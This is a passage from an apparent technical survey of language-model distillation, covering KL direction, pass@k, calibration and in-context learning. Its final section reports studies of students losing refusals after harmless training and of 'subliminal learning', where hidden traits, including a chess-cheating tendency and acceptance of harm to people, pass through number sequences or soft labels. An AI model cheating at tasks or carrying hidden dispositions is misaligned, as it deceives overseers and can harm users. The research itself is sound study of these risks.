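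5. Measure fidelity, with a control. Compare the student's agreement with that of a student distilled from a different teacher. If the two are equal, the student has become competent without becoming a copy, and the developer can't assume that it shares the teacher's calibration or other habits. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that distillation can change a model's social biases in ways that ordinary benchmarks don't show. Questions the teacher gets wrong are especially informative, because a student that gives the same unusual wrong answer probably learned it from the teacher.

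6. Repeat the training with several seeds. This shows whether a gain was luck. Three runs are a reasonable minimum, and the developer should report the spread as well as the average. More runs don't make up for a short test, however. With 30 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 9 points. Even with 500 questions, a lead of 2 points may mean little. If the student alone is right on 30 of them and the baseline alone on 20, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 20% of the time.

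## Facts, skills and breadth the student fails to inherit

A student can learn its teacher's problem-solving skills without gaining its factual knowledge. On-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL, which transfers skills well but new facts poorly. Forward KL recovers many of the missing facts. Depending on the subject, distillation either lets a student solve more problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. Some students also become overconfident or worse at using information in a prompt.

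### Random tables and branching calculations

Most hard questions require both facts and the skill to combine them, so a higher score doesn't show which of the two a student has gained. Tang and Yang separated them with made-up arithmetic in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*. Each fact is a table that assigns a random digit to each of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so a model can only memorise it. To combine two four-digit numbers, the model looks up one pair of digits at a time. Under table 3, for example, 1234 and 5678 give 9025, because the table turns 1 and 5 into 9, 2 and 6 into 0, and so on.

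The skill is carrying out several such steps in the right order. Write a ∘₁ b for the result of combining a and b with table 1. Three steps can form a chain or a tree:

chain: ((a ∘₁ b) ∘₂ c) ∘₃ d

tree: (a ∘₁ b) ∘₃ (c ∘₂ d)

Each step in a chain starts from the previous result, while in a tree the model has to keep one result while it works out another branch, then combine the two. The tests used seven steps.

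Tang and Yang first taught a student 20 tables and how to work through chains. They then made three teachers by training copies of the student further. One learned five new tables, another learned trees that used the original 20 tables, and the third learned both. An unchanged copy was the control. Each trained teacher scored at least 97.8% on its new material.

The students then wrote solutions to 20,000 prompts and learned to match a teacher's probabilities on them with reverse KL. These are averages over four models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters:

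| What only the teacher knew | Test | Student's accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Trees of shapes absent from all training | 79.1% | 88.1% |
| Five tables | One step with a new table | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Five tables | Seven-step chain of new tables | 0.5% | 2.6% |

When the teacher was the unchanged copy, students scored 0.7% on the trees and 0.03% on the single steps. In its written working, one student taught by the teacher with the new tables set out every step of a chain in the right order but filled in wrong numbers.

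The 13.1% score slightly understates the transfer of facts, because an answer counts only if all four digits are right. If digits fail independently, a student that gets 60% of its lookups right, compared with 10% for guessing, will get 13% of its answers right. The same requirement explains the near-zero score on chains, since a seven-step chain needs 28 correct lookups.

### Why reverse KL passes over facts

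On-policy distillation combines two choices, the source of the text and the direction of the KL, so Tang and Yang varied them separately in two models. With forward KL on the student's own text, accuracy on single steps with new tables rose from 11.0% to 54.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 33.0% to 94.1% in Gemma-2-2B. Scores were about the same with forward KL on the teacher's text. The source of the text mattered more for the skill, as both models gave correct solutions to new trees a higher probability after training on their own text than on the teacher's, with either KL direction.

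Tang and Yang's explanation is that reverse KL does little to raise an answer's probability when the student gives it almost none, as in the tea-and-coffee example. Suppose the teacher gives the right digit a probability of 0.991 and each of the other nine 0.001. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the student's logit for the right digit.

| Student before the update | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
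|---|---|---|
| Gives all ten digits 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Gives a wrong digit 0.991 and the rest 0.001 each | 0.99 | 0.014 |

Reverse KL helps a student about 70 times less than forward KL when the student is confident in the wrong digit, but almost as much when it is undecided. This explanation doesn't fit the experiment perfectly, because Tang and Yang found that their students often spread their probability over several digits they couldn't tell apart. Reverse KL should still have worked fairly well for those students, yet its loss leveled off well above zero.

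Reverse KL should be even less suited to real facts than to digits. The answer to a question about a person or place could be any of thousands of names, and a student that was never trained on the right one will likely assign it almost no probability.

Tang and Yang checked this with 809 questions about facts that became public in 2026, after Qwen3-4B's training data ended. They trained a teacher on the answers until it scored 84.6%, then distilled it into the student using the same questions. The student's accuracy on them fell from 11.3% to 9.6%, so it learned none of the facts. Distilling a second teacher, trained on mathematics, raised the student's score on 201 new competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%. The student solved 13 more problems, which closed about a quarter of the gap to that teacher.

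Tang and Yang did not try forward KL on these real facts, so the evidence for its large gains comes only from the invented tables. They also cite a case in which reverse KL may not be the obstacle. In SDFT, a form of on-policy self-distillation, a model learned new facts from a copy of itself that had the extra information in its prompt.

### Losses that pass on both

A developer doesn't have to choose between facts and skills. Tang and Yang tried several losses on Qwen3-4B, always with text the student had written:

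| Loss | New tables, one step | Trees of new shapes |
|---|---|---|
| None (before distillation) | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Reverse KL | 10.9% | 76.8% |
| Forward KL | 54.1% | 76.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 9.1% | 70.6% |
| Reverse KL, plus forward KL where the teacher is uncertain | 13.7% | 78.7% |
| ToDi | 64.3% | 86.4% |

ToDi did best on both tests, probably because it relies mostly on forward KL for tokens to which the student gives too little probability, such as those in a missing fact. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two, did no better on facts than reverse KL. Adding forward KL only where the teacher is uncertain also helped little with facts, probably because a teacher that has memorised a table is certain of its entries.

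Other methods keep the usual score on the student's token and add the teacher's alternatives. Song and Zheng describe AOPD, which gives the student the teacher's most likely tokens whenever the student's token scores zero or less. TGPO gives the student the teacher's single most likely token at every position and gradually reduces this help during training.

ToDi's lead of about 10 points comes from one model and one random seed, as do the other comparisons in the table. Tang and Yang used only small students and trained them with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters. Each teacher had the same size and starting point as its student, so limited capacity can't explain why these students missed facts. A student much smaller than its teacher would also be limited by its capacity, as Mistral's smallest pruned model probably was on TriviaQA.

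### Facts the student never saw

Soft labels can also carry facts missing from the student's training examples. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, had a GPT-2 teacher memorise 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each paired with one of 1,000 random classes. They trained students of the same architecture on the teacher's soft labels for some of the sequences and tested them on the others.

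| Share of sequences in the student's training | Accuracy on the remaining sequences |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

Guessing would give 0.1%. Hinton's student could recognise handwritten 3s without having seen any because digits share shapes, but these pairs have no common pattern.

A simpler teacher shows how this is possible. It is a classifier that multiplies 1,600 input numbers by 1,600 weights, adds up the results, and assigns one of two classes depending on whether the total is positive. It can memorise about 3,100 random labels. The total for each example gives the student an equation with 1,600 unknown weights, whereas the label gives only the total's sign. With the totals for 1,600 different examples, the student can solve for every weight, which makes it an exact copy of the teacher and lets it reproduce the other 1,500 labels too.

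The effect depends on the temperature. A very low temperature turns soft labels into hard labels, and a very high one makes all the probabilities equal, so both destroy the information. Behrens and Zdeborová used a temperature of 20 for GPT-2, whereas language models usually distil best at 1. They also found that setting the smallest values in each label to zero reduced the effect in small networks, so they suggest that the common practice of storing only the top probabilities may prevent students from recovering memorised facts.

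Copying a teacher closely can also keep a student from learning a rule the teacher missed. In another experiment, small transformers were trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Some teachers had memorised their training sums without finding the rule. At a temperature of 10, students copied these teachers and were just as bad at new sums. At 0.1, where the labels were almost hard, students with enough examples found the rule.

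Behrens and Zdeborová describe their results as a proof of concept, because the facts were artificial and the GPT-2 students had the same architecture as their teacher. Still, a student may learn something about confidential records even if a company leaves them out of the student's training set.

### More problems, or the same ones more often

A student can become more accurate by solving new kinds of problems or by more often solving those it already solved occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, using a large k.

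The *Qwen3 Technical Report* argues that on-policy distillation extends what a student can do. With distillation, pass@64 rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point left both figures unchanged. But each test has only 30 problems, so each rise represents one more problem solved.

A much larger study gave mixed results. In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distilled eight pairs of models and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Accuracy on a single attempt rose in every pair. The table gives the change at the largest number of attempts.

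| Subject | Student | Teacher | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3 base model, 1.7 billion | 4 billion, after reinforcement learning | −7.9 |
| | R1 student, 1.5 billion | 7 billion, after reinforcement learning | −4.0 |
| | R1 student, 1.5 billion | The student itself after reinforcement learning | −2.5 |
| | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 4 billion, after reinforcement learning | +4.3 |
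| Programming | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 8 billion | +7.2 |
| | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 4 billion, after reinforcement learning | +17.8 |
| Factual questions | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 8 billion, trained for accuracy on facts | +8.9 |
| | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 8 billion, trained to search | +8.5 |

On AIME 2024, the first student in the table gained 7.8 points with one attempt but lost 16.7 points, or five problems, with 1,024 attempts. Such a reversal appeared in 10 of 16 combinations of teacher and mathematics test, and in 12 of 16 when the training problems were different. None of the programming or factual combinations showed this reversal.

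Average accuracy can rise while pass@k falls because the two measures depend on different problems. If a student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose distillation raises the student's chance of solving one problem in a single attempt from 0.30 to 0.60 and lowers its chance on another from 0.002 to 0.0005. Average accuracy rises from 15% to 30%. With 1,024 attempts, the student was already almost certain to solve the first problem, but its chance of solving the second falls from 87% to 40%, so average pass@1024 falls from 94% to 70%. Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the teacher is better than the student on every problem.

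Pass@1024 also partly measures guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a student that gives many different answers will sometimes be right by luck. Ge and colleagues found that the wording of answers became less varied in the three mathematics pairs whose pass@1024 fell, and more varied in programming and factual questions. Part of the decline in mathematics could therefore come from fewer lucky guesses. The students tested on factual questions gained only 1.0 and 1.2 points with one attempt, so much of their larger gain with 1,024 attempts could come from naming more candidates. That would fit Tang and Yang's finding that students learn few new facts.

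Tang and Yang's tree experiments give better evidence that distillation can add a skill. Before distillation, their Qwen3-4B student solved 1.5% of the practice trees, even with 32 attempts at each. After distillation, the students scored 88.1% on new shapes, far too large a gain to come from using an existing skill more reliably. In mathematics, pretrained students may already have most of the skills their teachers use, so distillation has less to add.

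### Keeping a wide range of answers

The loss of range is better established than any remedy for it. Stopping training early may not prevent the loss. In one of Ge and colleagues' mathematics runs, pass@1024 on AIME 2026 had already fallen 10 points after 80 updates, while single-attempt accuracy had risen 3.1 points. Changing the training objective may not prevent it either, because several other on-policy methods showed the same pattern.

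Ge and colleagues suggest choosing the teacher with the number of attempts in mind. Their method works as follows:

1. The student answers each test problem many times before any distillation.
2. Two candidate teachers each score those answers by how likely they find the text.
3. For each problem, the method measures which teacher more strongly prefers the right answers to the wrong ones.
4. It averages this preference over the problems, giving each a weight of k p (1 − p)^k, where p is the student's accuracy. A large k gives more weight to problems the student rarely solves.

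This method picked the teacher whose student had the higher pass@k in 83.6% of 177 comparisons. The simpler rule of choosing the teacher with the higher pass@k was right in 59.6%. Most of that advantage came from the R1 student's two teachers, where the simple rule was right only 4.7% of the time and the new method 90.6%. With Qwen models, the simple rule did better in mathematics and programming. Removing the new method's weights lowered its overall accuracy only to 81.4%, and most of that accuracy seems to come from preferring right answers over wrong ones.

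Distillation during pretraining has a more consistent effect. In *Distilled Pretraining*, Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models with and without an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher. They trained the distilled models with forward KL alongside the ordinary next-token loss.

| Training | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 16 attempts | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
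| Ordinary, 125 billion tokens | 3.0 | 23.4 | 1.0 | 10.8 |
| 50% weight on distillation | 2.2 | 26.0 | 0.8 | 14.6 |
| 90% weight on distillation | 3.1 | 27.0 | 1.6 | 17.4 |
| Ordinary, 250 billion tokens | 4.4 | 27.0 | 2.4 | 16.3 |

The model with the most distillation was less accurate than a model trained on twice as much text when each had one attempt, but it matched or beat that model with 16 attempts, so its answers were more varied. The teacher had seen far more text than any of the students, but Goyal and colleagues still found an advantage on GSM8K and in programming when teacher and student had seen the same text. The advantage also lasted through later training on reasoning traces.

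Reinforcement learning after distillation can make such a model more reliable. In Qwen's comparison, it raised accuracy but not pass@64, so developers should not rely on it to restore the range of solutions the student has lost.

### Using information in the prompt

The same distilled pretraining can weaken in-context learning, the ability to pick up new information or a new pattern from the prompt. Goyal and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher on a trillion tokens, then trained 1-billion-parameter models on increasing amounts of the same text, with and without distillation. They tested the models on answering questions about a passage, finding facts scattered through a long document, and answering questions about a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training.

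Distillation helped less as the student's training text grew. At a trillion tokens, the distilled model had fallen behind the ordinary one on the long documents and the contradictory passages. It still did better on ordinary questions about a passage, scoring 55.3 on the reading test SQuAD, compared with 51.4 for the ordinary model. So the weakness is limited to finding and copying particular details.

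Goyal and colleagues trace this failure to induction heads, parts of a network that find where a token appeared earlier and copy what followed it. If a prompt introduces "Dr Okafor" and later mentions "Dr" again, an induction head predicts "Okafor". The real text gives "Okafor" a probability of 1, but an imperfect teacher may give it 0.9 and spread the rest over other names, which makes the soft label less precise than the text itself.

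Distillation does help where many continuations are possible, as Xie and colleagues also found. Goyal and colleagues analysed a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone. If p different tokens can follow a given token, ordinary training needs to see that token about p/ε² times to estimate their probabilities with a total error of ε. With ten possible continuations and an error of 0.1, that is about 1,000 times. A student with a perfect teacher needs to see the token only once, because the soft label contains all ten probabilities. When only one token can follow, ordinary training also needs just one example, so the soft labels that make a student's answers more varied don't help with exact copying.

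As a remedy, Goyal and colleagues propose leaving out the distillation loss where the teacher is most certain. In each passage, they dropped it at the 15% of positions with the lowest teacher entropy and trained on the real next token there instead. This recovered part of the performance lost on the long documents and the contradictory passages, and the average on 14 standard tests hardly changed.

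| Training on a trillion tokens | Average of 14 tests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.8 |
| Distillation everywhere | 34.1 |
| Distillation except at the most certain 15% of positions | 34.0 |
| Distillation except at the most certain 30% | 33.5 |

Dropping 30% of the positions helped on only one of the three kinds of in-context test. Goyal and colleagues call the remedy preliminary and tested it on one size of student. But it requires no extra resources, so it is worth trying for a model that has to work with long documents.

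### Confidence without the accuracy

A student that copies its teacher's probabilities may also copy the teacher's overconfidence. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) measured this on AQuA-RAT, a set of five-choice algebra questions, defining confidence as the average probability a model gives to its chosen answer across the test.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy |
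|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% |
| Student of the teacher | 48% | 26.6% |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% |
| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% |

The probe is a small classifier that predicts the answer from the teacher's internal activity instead of using the teacher's output probabilities. Using the probe's predictions as soft labels reduced the gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy from 21 points to 6, and made the student slightly more accurate. The method needs white-box access to the teacher. Both students' accuracy was not far above the 20% expected from guessing, so the result may not carry over to a student that can do the task.

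Matching averages is also a weak test of calibration. A student that is 29% confident about every question would pass it, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to check. If the average is the only problem, an easier correction is to run the student at a temperature above 1, which lowers its confidence but keeps its top answer. A small set of labelled questions is enough to choose the temperature.

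On-policy distillation may make overconfidence worse. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) attributes this to the teacher knowing more than the student. The teacher can justifiably be sure of an answer, but the student learns to be equally sure without the same knowledge. The paper proposes replacing the teacher's confidence with a target based on the student, while still using the teacher to improve the student's answers.

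Reverse KL can leave tokens the student is already confident about almost uncorrected, even when they are wrong. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) restores the correction on these tokens. The student's most common answers to MATH-500 problems were right more often than with standard on-policy distillation, and its expected calibration error was lower. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so it can detect errors that an overall average hides.

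The problem may be greater for agents, models that take many actions in a row. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a student's small errors lead it into situations its teacher would rarely meet. A confidence estimate fitted to the teacher will be too high for the student, because the teacher could have handled situations in which the student fails. On-policy training might reduce this mismatch, but the survey found no study that tested it. A developer who wants an agent to ask for help when unsure should therefore fit and check the confidence estimate on the student's own runs.

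### Rare facts, other languages and other tasks

Narrow training can damage abilities that the training data doesn't cover, but distillation on general text seems to broaden a student's abilities. In Lu and Liu's pretraining experiments, the best teacher lowered the student's perplexity on text like its training data by 4.3%. On 11 other collections, including news, law, medicine and computer programs, the best average improvement was 8.9%. Even a teacher of the student's size, trained on the same number of tokens, improved the student's results by 3.5% on the other collections and 1.0% on familiar text.

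This is only weak evidence about other languages. One of the 11 collections is multilingual, and an average over all of them could hide a loss in any one language. The training text was educational web pages, so the student got little training on anything else. A developer whose product serves several languages should distill on text in each language and test each one separately.

Evidence on rare facts is also limited. Distilled pretraining does not seem to reduce factual recall overall. In Goyal and colleagues' trillion-token comparison, the distilled model scored 33.7 on TQA, a question-answering test, and the model pretrained without distillation scored 29.7. But a rare fact may appear only once or twice in the student's training text, and a small model has less capacity to store it.

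With retrieval, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the student doesn't need to store such facts and a developer can update them without retraining. But the student must find details in a long prompt and use them even when they contradict what it learned in training, and Goyal and colleagues' distilled model was weak at this. None of these experiments tested retrieval as a remedy, so a developer should test it on documents that contradict what the student learned. If the student must supply the facts without documents, forward KL or ToDi is the better choice.

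Mixed training data and a low learning rate, which Piskorz and colleagues found very important, are sensible precautions for preserving general ability. Tang and Yang used a low learning rate to distill mathematics into their student, and its factual accuracy fell slightly, from 11.3% to 10.8%. The direct training that produced their fact teacher caused a larger drop in its mathematics score, from 17.4% to 13.9%.

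In their invented arithmetic, Tang and Yang mixed earlier tasks into the teachers' training on trees or new tables. These repeated tasks made up 40% of the training text. The teachers that learned trees then scored almost perfectly on problems that required the original 20 tables, so they had not forgotten the tables. Tang and Yang ran no comparison without the repeated tasks, and 40% may be more than necessary. A developer can find a suitable share by training on two or three mixtures and comparing each student with its pre-distillation baseline on tasks outside the new material.

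## Safety behaviour and unintended traits in the student

Distillation does not reliably pass on a teacher's refusals. A student can learn them when the training text includes harmful requests. Without such requests, the student is not trained to refuse them and may start to comply with requests it used to refuse. A student can also pick up the teacher's preferences from text with no visible link to them, mostly when both models start from the same base model. This is less likely for a small student from another model family, but it can still happen.

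### Refusals lost in harmless training

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tests distillation on three small chat models that already refused most harmful requests. The researchers trained each student with a larger teacher from the same model family on Dolly, the everyday instructions used in the MiniLLM experiments. They trained each student both with and without its chat template, the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

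The table gives the share of harmful requests that each student complied with on two tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Overlap measures how closely each student's answers to ordinary instructions match reference answers.

| Student | Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | None | 12.2% | 26.7% | 19.8 |
| | With template | 39.8% | 30.9% | 29.0 |
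| | Without template | 29.8% | 27.4% | 24.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | None | 11.6% | 16.0% | 22.4 |
| | With template | 19.6% | 51.4% | 30.2 |
| | Without template | 14.3% | 19.2% | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | None | 17.7% | 36.3% | 22.5 |
| | With template | 30.8% | 41.0% | 29.0 |
| | Without template | 17.8% | 34.9% | 24.0 |

Leaving out the template avoided most of the damage, except for Llama on HarmBench, but also lost 47% to 84% of the improvement in overlap.

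Gemma complied with 18.3% of SORRY-Bench requests when only the student used the template, compared with 51.4% when both the student and the teacher used it. These figures fit poorly with the conclusion of Budathoki and colleagues, who blame the student's template more than the teacher's.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) cites earlier findings that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text, without a teacher, can also weaken refusals. One plausible reason is that the model does what the user asks in every training example.

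### Safety and honesty after reasoning training

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared R1's six students with instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of the same sizes on a Chinese safety benchmark. On average, the students refused 59.4% of risky questions, compared with 60.7% for the other models, and gave responsible answers to 50.7%, compared with 55.6%. But they gave fewer harmful answers, 3.1% compared with 5.6%.

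Some individual results changed more than these averages. On multiple-choice questions about discrimination, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 36.1%, while its comparison model scored 61.5%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student, however, outscored its comparison model on the multiple-choice test overall.

DeepSeek appears to have started most of these students from base models without the same instruction tuning. If so, the comparison mixes safety behaviour that distillation removed with behaviour the students never learned. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports less ambiguous evidence that simple distillation for reasoning systematically weakened safety, whether long reasoning was switched on or off.

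Students may also imitate the appearance of careful decision-making. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), whether R1's 8-billion-parameter student refused a request depended largely on the first sentence of its reasoning, while the decision developed more gradually in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The paper suggests that learning to copy reasoning traces may partly explain the difference.

The evidence suggests that distillation also increases hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that reasoning models made by distillation alone did worse on two tests of factual recall than their non-reasoning counterparts, while models that also had reinforcement learning did better than their counterparts. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also found more hallucination in distilled models, but found it after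 reinforcement learning too. The first paper measured accuracy, which falls whether a student invents an answer or no longer knows it.

### Teaching refusals on purpose

Safety behaviour can pass from teacher to student when the training prompts elicit it. The teacher in *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had rewritten harmful documents in its pretraining text. The student was SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size. It wrote responses to prompts from SafeLM's safety text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities on those responses. It also trained on general instructions and safety examples.

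The researchers then fine-tuned every model on school mathematics, as a customer might, and tested it again:

| Safety training | Complied with harmful requests, before mathematics | After mathematics | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0 |
| SafeLM as teacher, teacher's text | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5 |
| SafeLM as teacher, student's text | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2 |
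| Ordinary safety-trained teacher, student's text | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1 |
| SafeLM itself, with safety examples | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4 |

All the models looked safe straight after distillation, so a test at that point would not have shown the difference. The best student had much of SafeLM's resilience without its low ability. The source of the text may not be the only reason for the student's resilience, since the runs on the teacher's text used forward KL and those on the student's text used reverse KL.

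The benefit was smaller in another model family. After the mathematics training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student complied with 11.6% of harmful requests, compared with 18.7% for one trained on safety examples only. In a test with SmolLM2, the benefit disappeared when a fifth or more of the later fine-tuning data was harmful.

Training a student on the text of a teacher's refusals can make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), three students trained this way became easier to trick into harmful answers and worse at GSM8K mathematics problems. Training only on simple refusals made two of them slightly safer than before distillation, by 1.7 and 6.7 percentage points, but Gemma 2 was still 7.0 points less safe. The loss in mathematics remained.

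A larger teacher does not necessarily produce a safer student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found no simple relation between a teacher's size or ability and the safety of students that learned from its reasoning about safety, although students of small teachers did lose more general ability. Students can also learn to refuse harmful requests without inheriting a teacher's excess caution. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its students did not copy this behaviour.

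### Repairs and their cost

The most direct repair is to train the student on safety examples after distillation. Zhang and colleagues used about 50,000 examples, a mixture of safety instructions and reasoning traces meant to protect the students' reasoning. The safety gain was modest, with the R1 students' average refusal rate rising from 59.4% to 66.9% and their harmful answers falling from 3.1% to 1.6%. The losses in capability were also modest. Across R1 and its students, changes on MATH-500 ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.1, and programming scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points.

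*SafeChain* (2025) presents its safety examples as long reasoning traces. It worked better than existing safety datasets on R1's 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students. However, a trace can end in a refusal and still teach bad habits. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes traces that never recognise a request as harmful, add dangerous details along the way or reach a conclusion that the final answer contradicts. Filtering with a safety classifier left many traces that wavered mildly about whether to help, and these were a main cause of the remaining failures.

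Training on safety examples from another model can make a student less capable. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), an R1 student's safety improved by 25.3% after it trained on examples written by Qwen3-8B. But whenever models from different families trained on each other's examples, they became noticeably worse at reasoning. ThinkSafe instead has the student write its own examples. The software flags harmful prompts to the student, then trains it on the refusals it produces. Like on-policy training, this keeps the training text close to the student's normal style.

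### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a stranger kind of transfer in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in Nature in 2026. They call it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, tells the teacher that it loves cats.
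2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A fresh copy of the same model, without the system prompt, trains on the remaining answers.
5. The researchers ask this student for its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

The student often names the teacher's favourite animal as its own. In a replication reported in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the student named cats 87% of the time.

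The filter rules out any mention of cats, so the preference must affect the numbers themselves. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers among the teacher's answers, which sharply weakened the effect. They concluded that the signal lay in the order of the numbers, not in how often each appeared. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that this depends on the model. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, small Pythia models still acquired 40 to 92% of the preference, but OLMo models acquired only 5 to 36%.

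The 87% figure comes from a student trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter, while one trained on the same data by updating all its parameters named cats only 3% of the time. Nief and colleagues had called the effect an artefact of LoRA, but Feng and colleagues found that students with larger adapters also picked up the preference when training included a suitable penalty on large changes or more examples. Tang and colleagues produced the effect without any adapter. Developers who train small adapters to save memory therefore have more reason to check for hidden traits.

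The prompt used to check for an unintended trait also affects the result. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but 12.9% of the time without a system prompt.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that behaviour more worrying than animal preferences can pass to a student in the same way. One teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. After training only on that teacher's number sequences, the student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%. Another student learned to respond in French to 23.5% of prompts containing a woman's name and to none containing a man's. Skills can also transfer, as when a student trained on ordinary answers from a teacher specialised in counting letters improved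 at that task from 27.3% to 59.8%.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for students that start from the same parameters as their teacher. A simple version uses squared error. Let Δ be the list of small parameter changes that gave the teacher its preference, and let J describe how much each parameter affects the model's output on the training text. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. One training step of size η that reduces this difference changes the student's parameters by η JᵀJΔ. Multiplying that change by the teacher's, parameter by parameter, and adding up the results gives

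student's change · teacher's change = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher's direction, whatever the training text is about.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its liking for cats is b. Making the teacher like cats raises its b to 1, which also raises its output on numbers to 1. Training the student to match that output raises its a and b equally, to 0.5 each, which gives the right output on numbers but also raises its liking for cats to 0.5.

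A student from another family might compute its output on numbers as a − b. Matching the teacher would raise a to 0.5 and lower b to −0.5, which would weaken this student's preference for cats. Transfer is still possible when the two models don't share a starting point, but it is no longer guaranteed.

Tang and colleagues measured how much the shared start matters by training thousands of students on number sequences. The table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. This share would rarely exceed about 4% by chance. For those students only, the last column gives the median increase in the probability of naming that animal.

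| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can therefore transfer between models that do not share a starting point, but the transfer is far weaker. Most of the models tested were very small base models, and the strongest transfers between different models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

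### A small student from another family

A student smaller than its teacher cannot be an exact copy, so strong transfer through unrelated text is unlikely. Results with larger chat models support this. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), three animal preferences did not pass between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. The largest increase was 1.3 points, and four of the six rates fell. Dubiński and colleagues note that in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

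The risk is greater when the teacher is a further-trained copy of the student, which is also the kind of teacher that works best in on-policy distillation. Pruned students may also be at risk, because they start with part of the teacher's parameters.

Soft labels provide a more obvious route. In on-policy runs by Tang and colleagues, a preference for an animal passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, although the text never mentioned the animal. The preference showed in the teacher's probabilities, where words related to the animal entered the top ten far more often than before. When the researchers removed animal names from the loss, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one. Filtering the text is therefore not enough when the student also trains on the teacher's probabilities. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*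 (2026) found that harmful tendencies can also pass this way when the teacher only scores text the student has written.

Ordinary explanations can also pass a teacher's disposition to students from other model families. *Imprinting* used two versions of Qwen3-32B as teachers, one trained to accept a risk of harm to people in order to achieve a goal and the other to avoid it. Both answered the same science and general-knowledge questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers. None of the text concerned safety. After training students on these answers, the researchers gave them business decisions that pitted a goal against a risk to people. A Qwen2.5 student chose the safer option in 58.7% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the other. For Granite, an IBM model, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%.

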